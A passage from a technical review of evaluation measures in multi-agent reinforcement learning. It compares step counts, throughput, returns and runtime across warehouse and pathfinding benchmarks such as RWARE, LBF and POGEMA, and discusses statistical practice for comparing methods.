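while the number of steps in the episode is the larger of T₁ and T₂. A method that gets its slower agent to the goal sooner therefore improves on both measures at once. If it wins on steps and on reward, these are not two independent successes.

The overlap does let a reader estimate the number of collisions. The optimal total reward on GW_nju is 184. NegoSI fell short by 2.52 and NegoQ-VFT by 1.48. Each collision takes 9 from an agent's reward in addition to the lost step. If no solution beats 184, NegoSI's agents had at most 2.52 / 9 = 0.28 collision penalties per episode, and NegoQ-VFT's had at most 0.16. Both teams had learned to avoid nearly all collisions on this map, so the difference in coordination can't have been large.

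### Makespan, sum of costs and throughput

In a goal-reaching game that ends when every agent has arrived, steps per episode is the makespan. Teams with the same makespan can still differ in their sum of costs, which is the total of all agents' arrival times.

Suppose the three robots on one team arrive at steps 20, 20 and 20, and those on another at steps 20, 5 and 5. Both teams have a makespan of 20, but their sums of costs are 60 and 30. Their total rewards in the 2015 study would also differ, at 243 and 273 if no robots collide. Which measure matters depends on the job. If a lorry leaves once all three robots have loaded it, both teams are equally good. If a robot can start another task as soon as it arrives, the second team has 30 more robot-steps for other work.

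*A Summary of Adaptation of Techniques from Search-based Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2018) notes that the sum of costs is at least the makespan and at most the makespan times the number of agents. It also gives an instance in which no plan is best on both measures. In a simple case of this kind, robot A drives down a long aisle that robots B and C must each cross at a different point. Alone, A would need 20 steps and B and C would need 5 each, but A would reach each crossing at the same moment as the robot crossing there.

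| | Arrival times | Makespan | Sum of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waits one step before the first crossing | 21, 5, 5 | 21 | 31 |
| B and C each wait one step | 20, 6, 6 | 20 | 32 |

If A waits, B and C can both cross ahead of it, which gives a lower sum of costs. The makespan is lower if B and C wait. A learned team that seems to make a mistake by one measure may be acting optimally by the other.

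The sum of costs also depends on whether it includes waiting at the goal. According to Stern and colleagues, most work doesn't count the steps an agent waits at its goal unless it has to leave again. If an agent arrives in step 5, makes way for another in step 8 and returns for good in step 10, it adds 10 to the sum. An alternative is to count only the steps spent away from the goal, which would add 7. Both methods give the same result in the 2015 grid games, because agents there never leave the goal after arriving.

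The 2018 summary interprets the sum of costs as energy consumption, with each agent using one unit per step until it arrives. This assumes that a waiting robot uses as much energy as a moving one. Stern and colleagues mention another objective, "sum-of-fuel", which counts only moves.

Makespans are difficult to compare between teams of different sizes, because the slowest agent determines the result. If each robot independently has a 5% chance of being badly delayed, the chance that at least one is delayed is about 10% in a team of two and 64% in a team of 20. The average makespan therefore gets longer as the team grows, even if each robot performs just as well.

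Skrynnik and colleagues score lifelong pathfinding by throughput, the number of completed tasks divided by the episode length. Cardei and colleagues use the same measure for task allocation. If the number of tasks is fixed, throughput gives the same information as the number of steps. In the 2015 warehouse, two NegoSI robots completed 60 tasks in 449.9 steps, or 0.133 tasks per step, compared with 0.131 for CQ-learning. If the episode length is fixed, throughput depends only on the number of completed tasks.

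If episodes vary in length, average throughput depends on how it is calculated. Suppose two teams have to complete 10 tasks in each episode. One always takes 60 steps, while the other takes 20 steps in half of its episodes and 100 in the rest. Both average 60 steps. The steady team's throughput is 10/60, or about 0.17 tasks per step. The other team's is 0.5 in its short episodes and 0.1 in its long ones, which averages 0.3, so it looks nearly twice as productive. If the experimenter divides all completed tasks by all steps, both teams get 0.17.

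Throughput also depends somewhat on episode length, because no robot is carrying anything at the start. A team that makes its first delivery at step 30 and another every 20 steps after that has a throughput of 0.04 over 50 steps and 0.048 over 500.

None of these measures includes how long an individual order waits. RWARE, for example, has no penalty for leaving a request open, so a team could leave an order from the most remote shelf unfilled for the whole episode and still achieve high throughput by delivering from the others.

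### Step limits and failed episodes

Because most simulators have a step limit, the average number of steps depends on that limit as well as on the agents.

Suppose method A always finishes in 60 steps. Method B finishes in 20 steps in half of its episodes, and in the other half its robots block each other forever. If an unfinished episode counts as the full limit, the averages are:

| Step limit | Method A | Method B |
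|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 35 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 200 | 60 | 110 |

Changing the step limit can change which of two methods scores better on steps per episode, even if their policies stay the same. With a limit of 100 steps, method A, which always succeeds, ties with method B, which fails half the time. B wins with a limit of 50, because A never has time to finish, and A wins with a limit of 200.

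In *Resolving Implicit Coordination in Multi-Agent Deep RL with Deep Q-Networks & Game Theory*, Adams, Padmanabhan and Shekhar (2020) trained two agents to carry boxes to the centre of an 11 × 11 grid. An episode ended after four deliveries or 100 steps, whichever came first.

| Method | Average reward | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| One controller for both agents | 9.6 | 59 |
| Independent learners, separate rewards | 9.2 | 52 |
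| Independent learners, shared reward | 8.8 | 61 |
| Friend-Q | 0.82 | 100 |
| Nash-Q | 0.11 | 100 |

Friend-Q and Nash-Q did not learn the task, and both have a step count of exactly 100, the limit. Friend-Q earned about seven times as much reward as Nash-Q, but the step counts don't reflect this. With a limit of 200, both would probably have scored close to 200, and the gap between them and the methods that learned the task would have grown with no change in what the agents had learned.

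Of the three working methods, independent learners with separate rewards needed the fewest steps, while the single controller earned the most reward. The study gives no success rates, so the averages of 52 to 61 steps may combine quick successes with some episodes that reached the limit.

Averaging steps over only the successful episodes can penalise a method for solving difficult maps. Suppose method C solves only the easy half of the maps, in 20 steps each. Method D solves the easy maps equally fast and also solves the difficult ones, in 80 steps each. C then averages 20 steps and D averages 50, although D is at least as good as C on every map.

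For this reason, a step count over successful episodes needs a success rate beside it. According to Skrynnik and colleagues, pathfinding studies normally report both. However, the success rate gives no partial credit. If 29 of 30 robots arrive and one gets stuck, the episode counts as a failure. Stern and colleagues mention work that instead maximises the number of agents that arrive by a deadline, which gives credit for the 29.

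Skrynnik and colleagues also combine success and speed in one score. For each pathfinding problem, a method gets

(best sum of costs achieved by any method) / (its own sum of costs),

or 0 if it doesn't solve the problem. Failed episodes always count against a method here, and the step limit only matters if it decides whether a method finishes. But the score depends on which other methods take part. Suppose methods A and B from the example above each control a single agent, so that the sum of costs equals the number of steps. On the maps that B solves, B gets 1 and A gets 20/60, about 0.33. On the rest, A gets 1 and B gets 0. A is ahead on average, by 0.67 to 0.5. If a third method now enters that solves every map in 20 steps, A's score drops to 0.33 everywhere, while B keeps its 0.5. B overtakes A because of a change that involves neither of them.

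### Episodes of fixed length, and episodes that end in failure

In the original RWARE, every episode runs to its 500-step limit, so steps per episode is the same for a perfect team, a random team and a team that never moves.

Recent warehouse studies also use fixed episode lengths. Episodes last 50 steps in the adapted RWARE of *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, let RWARE episodes end only at the simulator's limit and compare teams by delivery rate. Allman, Thang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation*, a university course project, trained three robots in a 3D warehouse. The average return rose from 95.2 after 500,000 training steps to 238.6 after one million,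 while the episode length stayed at 200 steps.

Where a collision ends the episode, as in the Jumanji version of RWARE that Hidaoui and colleagues use, longer episodes are usually better. If a team has the same chance p of a collision in every step, and the limit is 500 steps, the average episode lasts

(1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰) / p

steps. This is about 99 steps for p = 0.01 and 394 for p = 0.001. The step count is then mainly a measure of safety, and a reader who takes a low number as a sign of speed will rank the teams backwards. A high number isn't sufficient either, because robots that stand still never collide. They reach step 500 without a single delivery.

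In Adams and colleagues' second task, an episode could end in failure. Two agents on a 5 × 5 grid had to reach opposite corners in the same time step. The episode ended as soon as either agent reached one of the two corners, and they received the reward of 100 only if both corners were occupied. The researchers trained two controllers, each with a different neural network and each controlling both agents. With the first, episodes took 7 steps on average and the reward was 71.5. With the second, they took 6 steps and the reward was 6.5. The second controller looks slightly better by step count, but most of its short episodes must have ended because one agent reached a corner before the other.

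The end of an episode has a clearer meaning in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025). The robots also have to all be at their goals at the same time, but a robot that arrives early doesn't end the episode. When the team succeeds, fewer steps mean that the robots were all in place sooner.

### Why researchers count steps

Step counts take little extra work to record, because every simulator already tracks the time step to enforce its limit. They are also easy to understand. If a team took 9 steps where 7 were possible, a reader can see that it wasted two, whereas a return of 91.39 means little without the reward rules.

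Rewards also differ from study to study. Adams and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a delivery, whereas the standard reward in RWARE is 1. In *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a robot receives 0.5 for delivering a shelf and 0.125 when its partner delivers one. Returns from these studies are therefore on different scales. Steps have the same unit everywhere, but step counts are directly comparable only if the tasks and movement rules also match.

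On small maps, a planner can compute the lowest possible number of steps. The 2015 study included this optimum, and it is the most informative column in the table because it shows that NegoSI, the best method on ISR at 7.48 steps, still took 25% more steps than necessary. Steps and throughput are also natural measures for comparing planners with learned policies, since planners don't collect rewards.

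Steps are closer than most rewards to what a warehouse operator cares about, because customers' waits and the cost of running robots both depend on time. Each step represents a fixed amount of simulated time, so a team that completes the same orders in 10% fewer steps should also be faster in practice, provided its robots don't stop and turn more often.

Even so, reinforcement learning researchers now rely more on other outcomes. Cardei and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of cooperative studies in which return, reward and win rate were the most common measures, and many environments had only one type of measure. They object to completion time, another usual outcome, for the same reason they object to return. Two teams can finish equally fast even though one wastes many more actions on conflicts.

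## Reward per episode and how it is averaged over runs

The learning algorithms try to maximise return, so Papoudakis and colleagues report it even for StarCraft battles, where researchers often give the share of battles won instead. The two measures can rank algorithms differently. In a battle of three agents against five enemies, IQL had the highest return, 21.15, and won 67% of its battles at best. IPPO had a return of 19.36 and won 72%.

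### What a return adds up

The meaning of a return depends on what the designer rewards. In LBF, the rewards for all the food in an episode add up to 1, so a return of 1.00 means that the team collected everything. The return doesn't show how long this took. With a limit of 50 steps, a team that finishes in step 12 and one that finishes in step 49 both score 1.00. An average return of 0.5 can mean that the team collected half of the food in every episode, or all of it in half of the episodes and none in the rest.

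In RWARE, the return counts deliveries and has no fixed maximum. A team that scores 20 delivers twice as much as one that scores 10, but judging how much better a team could do requires a planner's result for comparison.

The value of a delivery also depends on the reward setting. Suppose four robots deliver ten shelves in an episode. Under a shared reward, all four robots receive 1 for each delivery, instead of only the robot that made it. The total return from deliveries is then 40 if the software adds up the robots' returns, or 10 if it averages them.

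| | Sum over robots | Average over robots |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | 10 | 2.5 |
| Shared reward | 40 | 10 |

The same episode can therefore score anywhere from 2.5 to 40. Cardei and colleagues trained their RWARE teams on the sum of the individual rewards, so each delivery adds 1 to the team's return. A team total can hide very unequal individual rewards.

### Best and average return during training

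Policies change throughout training and sometimes get worse after improving, so a paper that reports one number per method has to choose a point on the learning curve or average over it.

Papoudakis and colleagues did both. For the best return, they averaged the five runs at each evaluation point and then took the highest average. The order of these steps can change the result. Suppose two runs score 10, 30, 10 and 30, 10, 10 at three evaluation points. Their averages are 20, 20 and 10, so the best return is 20. Taking each run's highest score first and then averaging would give 30.

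Even the more cautious version benefits from luck, because each method has 41 chances to produce a high score. An experimenter can reduce this effect by saving the best policy and testing it again on new episodes.

Because the average return over training also reflects learning speed, it can distinguish methods whose best returns are similar. On a 15 × 15 LBF task with four agents and five food items, the independent actor-critic method IA2C reached a best return of 0.93, and MAA2C, the same method with a centralised critic, reached 0.95. Their average returns over training were 0.59 and 0.73, so MAA2C must have learned the task sooner.

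This comparison is fair because both methods trained for 20 million steps. Off-policy methods trained for only 2 million steps on LBF, which lowers their averages. Suppose a method earns nothing for the first 500,000 steps and 1.00 from then on. Its average is 0.75 after 2 million steps and 0.975 after 20 million. On one small LBF task, the off-policy method IQL averaged 0.75 and the on-policy method IA2C averaged 0.97, a gap that could arise even if both learned equally fast.

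### Nine methods on 25 tasks

Papoudakis and colleagues published the final version of their benchmark in 2021, and later work often uses it as a reference point. The benchmark compares nine methods on six repeated matrix games, four navigation tasks with moving particles, five StarCraft battles, seven LBF tasks and three RWARE tasks.

The researchers tuned each method on one task per environment, using three seeds for every combination of settings. They then used the best settings on all tasks in that environment, with five new training runs per task. For RWARE, they tuned on the tiny warehouse with four robots.

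The table gives results for a small LBF task, in which two agents must pick up both food items together, and for the three RWARE tasks. The RWARE columns show best returns.

| Method | LBF, best | LBF, average | RWARE tiny, 2 robots | RWARE tiny, 4 robots | RWARE small, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| IA2C | 1.00 | 0.97 | 8.18 | 26.34 | 6.54 |
| IPPO | 1.00 | 0.94 | 20.22 | 31.82 | 19.78 |
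| MADDPG | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| COMA | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| MAA2C | 1.00 | 0.97 | 8.38 | 32.50 | 10.30 |
| MAPPO | 1.00 | 0.95 | 21.16 | 49.42 | 27.00 |
| VDN | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| QMIX | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Six methods reached a perfect best return on the LBF task, so the task can't show which of them is best. Only MADDPG and COMA, whose centralised critics take the agents' actions as input, did clearly worse.

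Methods can also tie because they all fail in the same way. In one of the matrix games, two players each choose one of three actions for 25 rounds. They earn 10 per round if one picks the first action and the other picks the third, and 2 if both pick the second. If both pick the first or both the third, they lose between 25 and 100, depending on the version. The best possible return is 250. In all four versions, every method scored about 50 because the players settled on the safe second action.

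The differences on RWARE are much larger. With four robots in the tiny warehouse, four methods learned the task and five essentially didn't. MAPPO's reward of 49.42 per episode is about one delivery every ten steps, while QMIX's 0.30 is about three deliveries in ten episodes.

Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the failure of value decomposition to rare rewards. Another possible cause is that VDN and QMIX, like the other off-policy methods, IQL and MADDPG, trained for only 4 million steps, a tenth as many as the four successful methods. More training isn't sufficient, though, because COMA also trained for 40 million steps and failed.

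The uncertainty varies a lot. In the tiny four-robot warehouse, MAPPO's reward per episode is 49.42 ± 1.22 (95% confidence interval), while IPPO's is 31.82 ± 10.71. In the two-robot warehouse, IPPO's 20.22 doesn't differ significantly from MAPPO's 21.16.

Some of the results also depend on whether the robots share a network, a choice that has little to do with the methods. In the main comparison, all robots on a team use the same network, with the robot's identity as an extra input. With this setup, IPPO and MAA2C had similar returns in the tiny four-robot warehouse (31.82 and 32.50). When each robot had its own network, IPPO's return fell to 14.10, less than half of MAA2C's 31.56.

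### Eleven methods in 2025

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tests eleven methods, including several newer ones, on harder tasks. Every method trained for 10 million steps on LBF and 40 million on RWARE, using default settings or those from its original paper, without extensive tuning. The score is the mean return, over five seeds, of the best policy from late in training.

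For RWARE, they used the "hard" setting, with half as many requests. The table shows eight of the methods.

| Method | Tiny, 2 robots | Tiny, 4 robots | Small, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 2.91 ± 0.82 | 17.10 ± 5.31 | 4.14 ± 2.12 |
| MAA2C | 2.25 ± 0.62 | 6.87 ± 7.12 | 1.38 ± 1.26 |
| HAPPO | 1.46 ± 2.06 | 24.07 ± 0.71 | 9.69 ± 3.19 |
| MAT-DEC | 6.00 ± 8.49 | 27.85 ± 19.71 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
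| EOI | 6.58 ± 3.92 | 12.09 ± 4.59 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| QMIX | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| QPLEX | 0.61 ± 0.45 | 11.73 ± 10.81 | 0.94 ± 0.63 |
| CDS | 4.00 ± 2.30 | 27.37 ± 6.88 | 4.11 ± 0.32 |

The method with the highest mean differs by warehouse. It is EOI, which encourages agents to behave differently from each other, in the first, MAT-DEC, which uses a transformer network, in the second, and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO, in the third. MAPPO, which won in all three warehouses in 2021, does not have the highest mean in any of them.

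QPLEX is a value decomposition method, and CDS builds on it by encouraging agents to differ from one another while sharing useful experience. Both can learn the tiny four-robot task, so Papadopoulos and colleagues dispute the earlier conclusion that value decomposition needs frequent rewards. QMIX still failed with ten times as many training steps as in 2021, although this version of the task was harder.

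The methods rank very differently on LBF than on RWARE. HAPPO and CDS, two of the best methods on RWARE, scored 0.00 on six of the seven LBF tasks. MAA2C had the highest mean on four of them, including 0.71 on a 30 × 30 grid with seven agents. On one task, with three agents on an 11 × 11 grid, even the best method, QMIX, scored only 0.08, and the other ten scored 0.00.

Some of these means are probably far from what any single team scored. QPLEX scored 0.60 ± 0.49 on a 9 × 9 LBF task. The paper describes the ± values as 75% confidence intervals, but this one equals the standard deviation of three perfect runs and two complete failures. MAT-DEC's 27.85 ± 19.71 in the tiny four-robot warehouse would also fit two teams with about 42 deliveries each and a third with none. If that is what happened, MAT-DEC produced the best teams in the table but was less reliable than HAPPO, whose result of 24.07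 ± 0.71 makes a failed run unlikely.

### The same warehouse with different winners

The 2021 and 2025 benchmarks used different versions of the warehouse task, so it isn't surprising that their results differ. Other papers have used the same layouts and numbers of robots and requests as the 2021 benchmark, but their results also differ from that benchmark's.

| Source | Warehouse | Training steps (millions) | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
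|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papoudakis and colleagues | Tiny, 2 robots, v1 | 40; QMIX 4 | 20.22 | 21.16 | 0.14 |
| Allman and colleagues | Tiny, 2 robots, v2 | IPPO 5 or 20; QMIX 20 | 0.38 or 0.13 | – | 3.25 |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | Small, 4 robots, v1 | 40; QMIX 4 | 19.78 | 27.00 | 0.06 |
| Cardei and colleagues | Small, 4 robots, v2 | 40 | 2.71 | 0.12 | – |

In the two-robot warehouse, IPPO beat QMIX by a factor of more than 100 in the first study and lost to it by a factor of more than eight in the second. In the four-robot warehouse, MAPPO ranked first in the first study with 27 deliveries per episode, but in the second it made about one delivery every eight episodes and ranked behind IPPO.

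#### QMIX and IPPO with two robots

QMIX may have improved because longer exploration gave it more deliveries to learn from. In the 2021 benchmark, its probability ε of a random action fell from 1 to 0.05 within the first 50,000 steps, or 100 episodes. A random team in Allman and colleagues' test made 0.05 deliveries per episode, so even a fully random team would make only about five deliveries in 100 episodes. Allman and colleagues let ε fall over 5 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, in which a random team would make about 500. They also stored more past experience and trained for five times as long. With default settings, they saw no learning after 2 million steps.

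IPPO's decline is harder to explain. In 2021 it trained for 40 million steps, compared with 5 million for the better of the two IPPO versions in the later study and 20 million for the other. But the earlier IPPO teams didn't need all 40 million steps. Their best return was 20.22 and their average over training was 12.63. Since the second half of training can't have averaged more than 20.22, the first half must have averaged at least

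2 × 12.63 − 20.22 = 5.04.

These teams therefore averaged about five deliveries per episode over their first 20 million steps, while the later IPPO made 0.13 after the same amount of training. The shorter training alone can't explain the gap. The simulator's version number had changed in the meantime, and the settings may also have differed. Allman and colleagues list detailed settings only for QMIX.

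The course project concludes that value decomposition has a substantial advantage over independent learning in this warehouse, but the evidence is weak. The project reports neither the number of training runs nor any measure of uncertainty for these returns. Its QMIX also made only about a sixth as many deliveries as the 2021 IPPO, so the comparison may mostly show that the project's own IPPO didn't work.

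#### MAPPO with four robots

The drop from 27.00 to 0.12 is more puzzling because both studies used the EPyMARL library, trained MAPPO for 40 million steps and ran five seeds.

Cardei and colleagues counted one delivery for each robot that received a positive reward in a time step. If every robot received the reward, this rule would count one delivery four times, so it could make the total too high but can't explain a low one. Choosing the best evaluation point in 2021 can't explain much of the difference either, because MAPPO's average over the whole of training was still 18.12.

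The settings are a possible cause. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned MAPPO for RWARE, while Cardei and colleagues started from the library's standard settings and didn't search for better ones for each environment. However, Papadopoulos and colleagues also used the library's default settings, and their MAPPO scored 4.14 in the same warehouse with half as many requests, so untuned settings don't always reduce MAPPO's reward to almost nothing.

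The studies also tested their policies differently. In the 2021 study, MAPPO's agents drew their actions at random from the learned probabilities during evaluation. In the 2026 study they acted deterministically, which normally means choosing the most probable action. Suppose a robot waits with probability 0.40, moves forward with probability 0.35 and turns with probability 0.25. If it draws its actions at random, it stops waiting in less than two steps on average. If it always takes the most probable action, it keeps waiting until its observation changes, which may not happen before the episode ends.

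The 2021 benchmark used version 1 of RWARE and the 2026 study used version 2. Neither paper tests whether the version, settings or evaluation rule caused the difference. One could find out by training MAPPO with the 2021 settings on version 2 and evaluating the same policies under both rules. Until someone does this, anyone who claims that MAPPO is good or bad at RWARE has to specify the version, settings and evaluation rule.

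### What 75 papers reported

Such disagreements also occur outside warehouse simulators. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviews 75 conference papers accepted between 2016 and 2022.

A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many didn't state how often they evaluated their agents or how many episodes they used, and most trained only a few teams per method. About 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a new method to see which ones matter.

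QMIX was the most popular method, so the reviewers compared its results across papers. Its reported win rates on the StarCraft map MMM2 varied widely. Differences in game version and training length explained some of the variation. But results still differed between papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported, so some of the causes must have been details the papers left out.

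The review also shows that the choice of tasks can change how methods compare. The StarCraft benchmark has 23 maps, and papers typically report only a few of them. Gorsane and colleagues took the original data for four methods on 14 maps, with five runs each. Over all 14 maps, QMIX performed better than VDN and learned faster. On a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common mix in the literature, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so a researcher who chooses after seeing the results has many chances to find a favourable set.

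The choice of tasks can also change which algorithm scores higher on grid worlds. In the 2021 benchmark, QMIX beat MAPPO on both LBF tasks in which agents see only two cells in each direction, 1.00 to 0.85 and 0.90 to 0.72. Someone who tested only these tasks could conclude that QMIX copes better with limited sight. On the three 15 × 15 tasks, MAPPO scored between 0.70 and 0.96, and QMIX never scored above 0.25. Averaged over all seven tasks, MAPPO scored 0.86 and QMIX 0.60.

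### Better ways to average and compare

Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard procedure whose statistical tools come from Agarwal and colleagues' work on single-agent learning. An example with two methods, two tasks and four training runs per task, scored from 0 to 1, shows how these tools work.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Method B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 |

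The mean is 0.50 for A and 0.51 for B, so B appears slightly better. Its lead comes entirely from two exceptional runs.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. With eight scores per method, it drops two at each end. The middle four scores are all 0.5 for A and are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 for B. The interquartile means are 0.50 and about 0.38, which puts A well ahead.

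The probability of improvement is the chance that a randomly chosen run of A beats a randomly chosen run of B on the same task. Each task has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of runs. Every run of A beats three of B's four runs, so A wins 12 of the 16 pairs on each task, or 75%. This measures how often A wins but not by how much, so it would stay at 75% if all of A's runs were only 0.01 better than B's three ordinary runs.

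Bootstrap intervals show how much a result depends on which runs were in the sample. For each task, a computer draws four runs from the four that exist, putting each back before drawing the next, so some runs can appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates the interquartile mean of the new sample and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The bootstrap is "stratified" because it draws separately for each task, which keeps the tasks equally represented.

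The middle 90% of the results here runs from 0.475 to 0.525 for A and from 0.35 to 0.70 for B. A looks better on two of the three measures, but its interval lies entirely inside B's, so four runs per task are too few to be sure. Gorsane and colleagues recommend 95% intervals and ten runs per task. Going from five runs to ten narrows an ordinary confidence interval for the mean by about 30%.

The interquartile mean leaves out the best and worst quarters of runs, which matter for some purposes. If a warehouse operator can train four teams and keep the best one, B is the better choice, since one of its four teams gets a perfect score on each task. An operator who can train only one team would want to know how bad the worst runs are, but a method that fails completely in a fifth of its runs can have the same interquartile mean as one that never fails. It therefore helps to publish the score of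 every run, or a performance profile, which shows what share of runs exceeds each possible score.

#### Putting different tasks on one scale

Before a researcher can combine LBF's returns of up to 1 with RWARE's returns of up to 50, they need a common scale. Papoudakis and colleagues and Gorsane and colleagues both use

(return − lowest return of any method) / (highest return − lowest return),

calculated separately for each task. The best method on a task gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

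Min-max normalised scores depend on which methods are compared, as does the pathfinding score of Skrynnik and colleagues. On a 10 × 10 LBF task in the 2021 benchmark, IA2C and MAA2C scored 1.00, MAPPO 0.99 and IPPO 0.98. If a study compared only these four methods, MAPPO's normalised score would be 0.5 and IPPO's would be 0, although both collected almost all the food. Adding COMA, which scored 0.19, would raise them to 0.99 and 0.98. Using fixed references for 0 and 1, such as a random team and a planner, would avoid this problem.

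#### The rest of the procedure

The proposal also sets default training lengths of 2 million steps for off-policy methods and 20 million for on-policy methods, with 32 evaluation episodes every 10,000 steps. After training, the researcher tests the best policy from each run on 320 episodes, so that a lucky evaluation during training affects the result less. These defaults mostly reflect earlier practice on StarCraft. The training lengths may be too short for RWARE, where the published results used up to 40 million steps.

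Gorsane and colleagues want environment designers to specify a fixed minimum set of tasks, so that authors can't choose the ones that suit their method. They also ask authors to test on more than one environment, tune all methods with the same computing budget, and publish their settings, code and raw results. But researchers may end up tuning their methods to a fixed task set. By 2021 the best win rate was close to 100% on most of the 14 popular StarCraft maps.

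### Practice since the review

The newer studies follow some of these recommendations. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a much wider range of environments than most earlier papers and published their code. In their tests, several methods that had led on StarCraft or a football simulator did worse than older, simpler ones, which supports the concern that researchers had tuned their methods to a few benchmarks. But Papadopoulos and colleagues trained five teams per method instead of ten and averaged with the ordinary mean, even though some of the methods seem to either succeed or fail completely.

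Cardei and colleagues also reported ordinary means over five runs, but they added 95% confidence intervals and significance tests and released their code. In STAT, their task allocation testbed, mean returns with five agents and 100 tasks ranged from 5,900 for VDN to 6,144 for QTRAN, both value decomposition methods. None of the other seven methods differed significantly from QTRAN, so a ranking based on the means would have little support. With only five runs, though, a real difference could have gone undetected.

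In seven of the nine STAT configurations, MAPPO and IPPO have the same mean return to two decimal places. This is probably because every agent in STAT observes the whole state, so MAPPO's centralised critic has no extra information. If the two programs then start from the same seeds, they can carry out the same calculations and produce the same teams. A reader who counts wins and treats the two scores as independent results would then count the same evidence twice.

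## Runtime

Papers use "runtime" for at least three quantities: how fast the simulator runs, how long training takes, and how long the trained agents need to choose their next actions. The average runtimes in the NegoSI study, for example, measure how long a program took, so a warehouse operator can't infer from them how long the robots would need.

Training a method and running it can require very different hardware. *GRAND* (2025) trains a network to guide the assignment of tasks to robots. Training took about 24 hours on a GPU with 48 GB of memory, but in the evaluation all methods ran on a single CPU thread with 16 GB. A warehouse that only uses the trained network therefore doesn't need the GPU.

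### Simulator speed

Simulator speed matters mostly to researchers, because a method that needs 40 million training steps is practical only if those steps are quick. Skrynnik and colleagues measured POGEMA's speed on one processor core, with agents acting at random on a 32 × 32 map. They counted observations rather than time steps. Each agent receives one observation per time step, so dividing the count by the number of agents gives the number of steps.

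| Agents | Observations per second | Time steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,684 | 20,684 |
| 32 | 96,918 | 3,029 |
| 64 | 111,976 | 1,750 |

With 64 agents instead of one, POGEMA produces about five times as many observations per second but completes about a twelfth as many steps. In another test, with a million agents on a much larger map, it produced 68,701 observations per second, but each step took about 15 seconds.

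The POGEMA paper (Skrynnik et al.) and the CAMAR paper (Pshenitsyn et al.) both classify simulators by whether they exceed 10,000 steps per second, but RWARE passes in the first and fails in the second. Papoudakis et al. measured 0.45 to 0.80 milliseconds per step for RWARE, or about 1,250 to 2,200 steps per second. Counting each of four robots' observations separately would still give fewer than 10,000. RWARE could exceed the threshold on a faster computer or with several copies running at once, so the classification means little without the hardware and the unit.

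The processor alone makes a considerable difference to speed. In the test with 64 agents, an older server processor produced 69,121 observations per second and an Apple laptop chip produced 189,624.

Running many copies of a simulator in parallel increases the total number of steps per second. With 64 worker processes on a 32-core processor, each running two copies of POGEMA, Skrynnik and colleagues reached 3.1 million observations per second. GPU simulators rely on parallel copies even more. In figures the POGEMA paper cites for a grid game in JaxMARL, a library of GPU simulators, one copy runs at 2,480 steps per second and 10,000 copies together run at 14.6 million. Each of the 10,000 copies runs at only 1,460 steps per second, so running them in parallel doesn't speed up any single episode.

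A simulator's design also affects its runtime. CAMAR represents every object as a circle, and walls as rows of small circles. To check for a collision, it only computes the distance between two centres, which a GPU can do for many pairs at once. Pshenitsyn and colleagues report more than 100,000 steps per second for CAMAR.

Skrynnik and colleagues acknowledge that POGEMA, which runs on CPUs, is slower than GPU simulators when very many copies of the environment run in parallel. They argue that few methods can make good use of that much data, and that running the simulator on the CPU leaves the GPU free to train the networks, which is often the slowest part of a large experiment.

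### Training time

Training time depends on the simulator's speed, the number of steps, and how much computation the algorithm does on the data from each step. It matters to researchers, who may have to train dozens of teams for one comparison, and to operators who have to retrain their robots when the warehouse changes.

The number of steps is a poor guide to training time when the algorithms differ. For the POGEMA comparison, IQL, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX each trained for a million steps, which took about 5 hours on a GPU. MAMBA, which also learns a model of its environment, took 20 hours for 200,000 steps of one-shot pathfinding and six days for 50,000 steps of lifelong pathfinding. The lifelong run had a twentieth as many steps as each of the other four algorithms but took about 29 times as long. Skrynnik and colleagues didn't train the specialised pathfinding methods because they could download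 the trained networks, but a comparison that includes such methods shouldn't treat their training time as zero.

Running a whole benchmark takes a lot of computation. Papoudakis and colleagues used 138,916 CPU hours and no GPUs, which is nearly 16 years on a single processor, not counting the hyperparameter search.

#### Ten times as many steps

Papoudakis and colleagues considered it fair to train on-policy methods for ten times as many steps because, if "the simulator is reasonably fast", these methods are not generally slower in wall-clock time.

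A rough calculation shows why the condition is necessary. If a method trains for N steps, and each step takes s seconds to simulate and u seconds of learning on average, training takes

N × (s + u)

seconds. At 0.80 milliseconds per step, the slowest warehouse task needs 8.9 hours of simulation for 40 million steps and 0.9 hours for 4 million. The off-policy method therefore has 8 more hours for learning before it becomes the slower one, even if the on-policy method's own learning takes no time. Spread over 4 million steps, this is 7.2 milliseconds per step. An off-policy method could plausibly use that much, since it goes back to its stored experience again and again.

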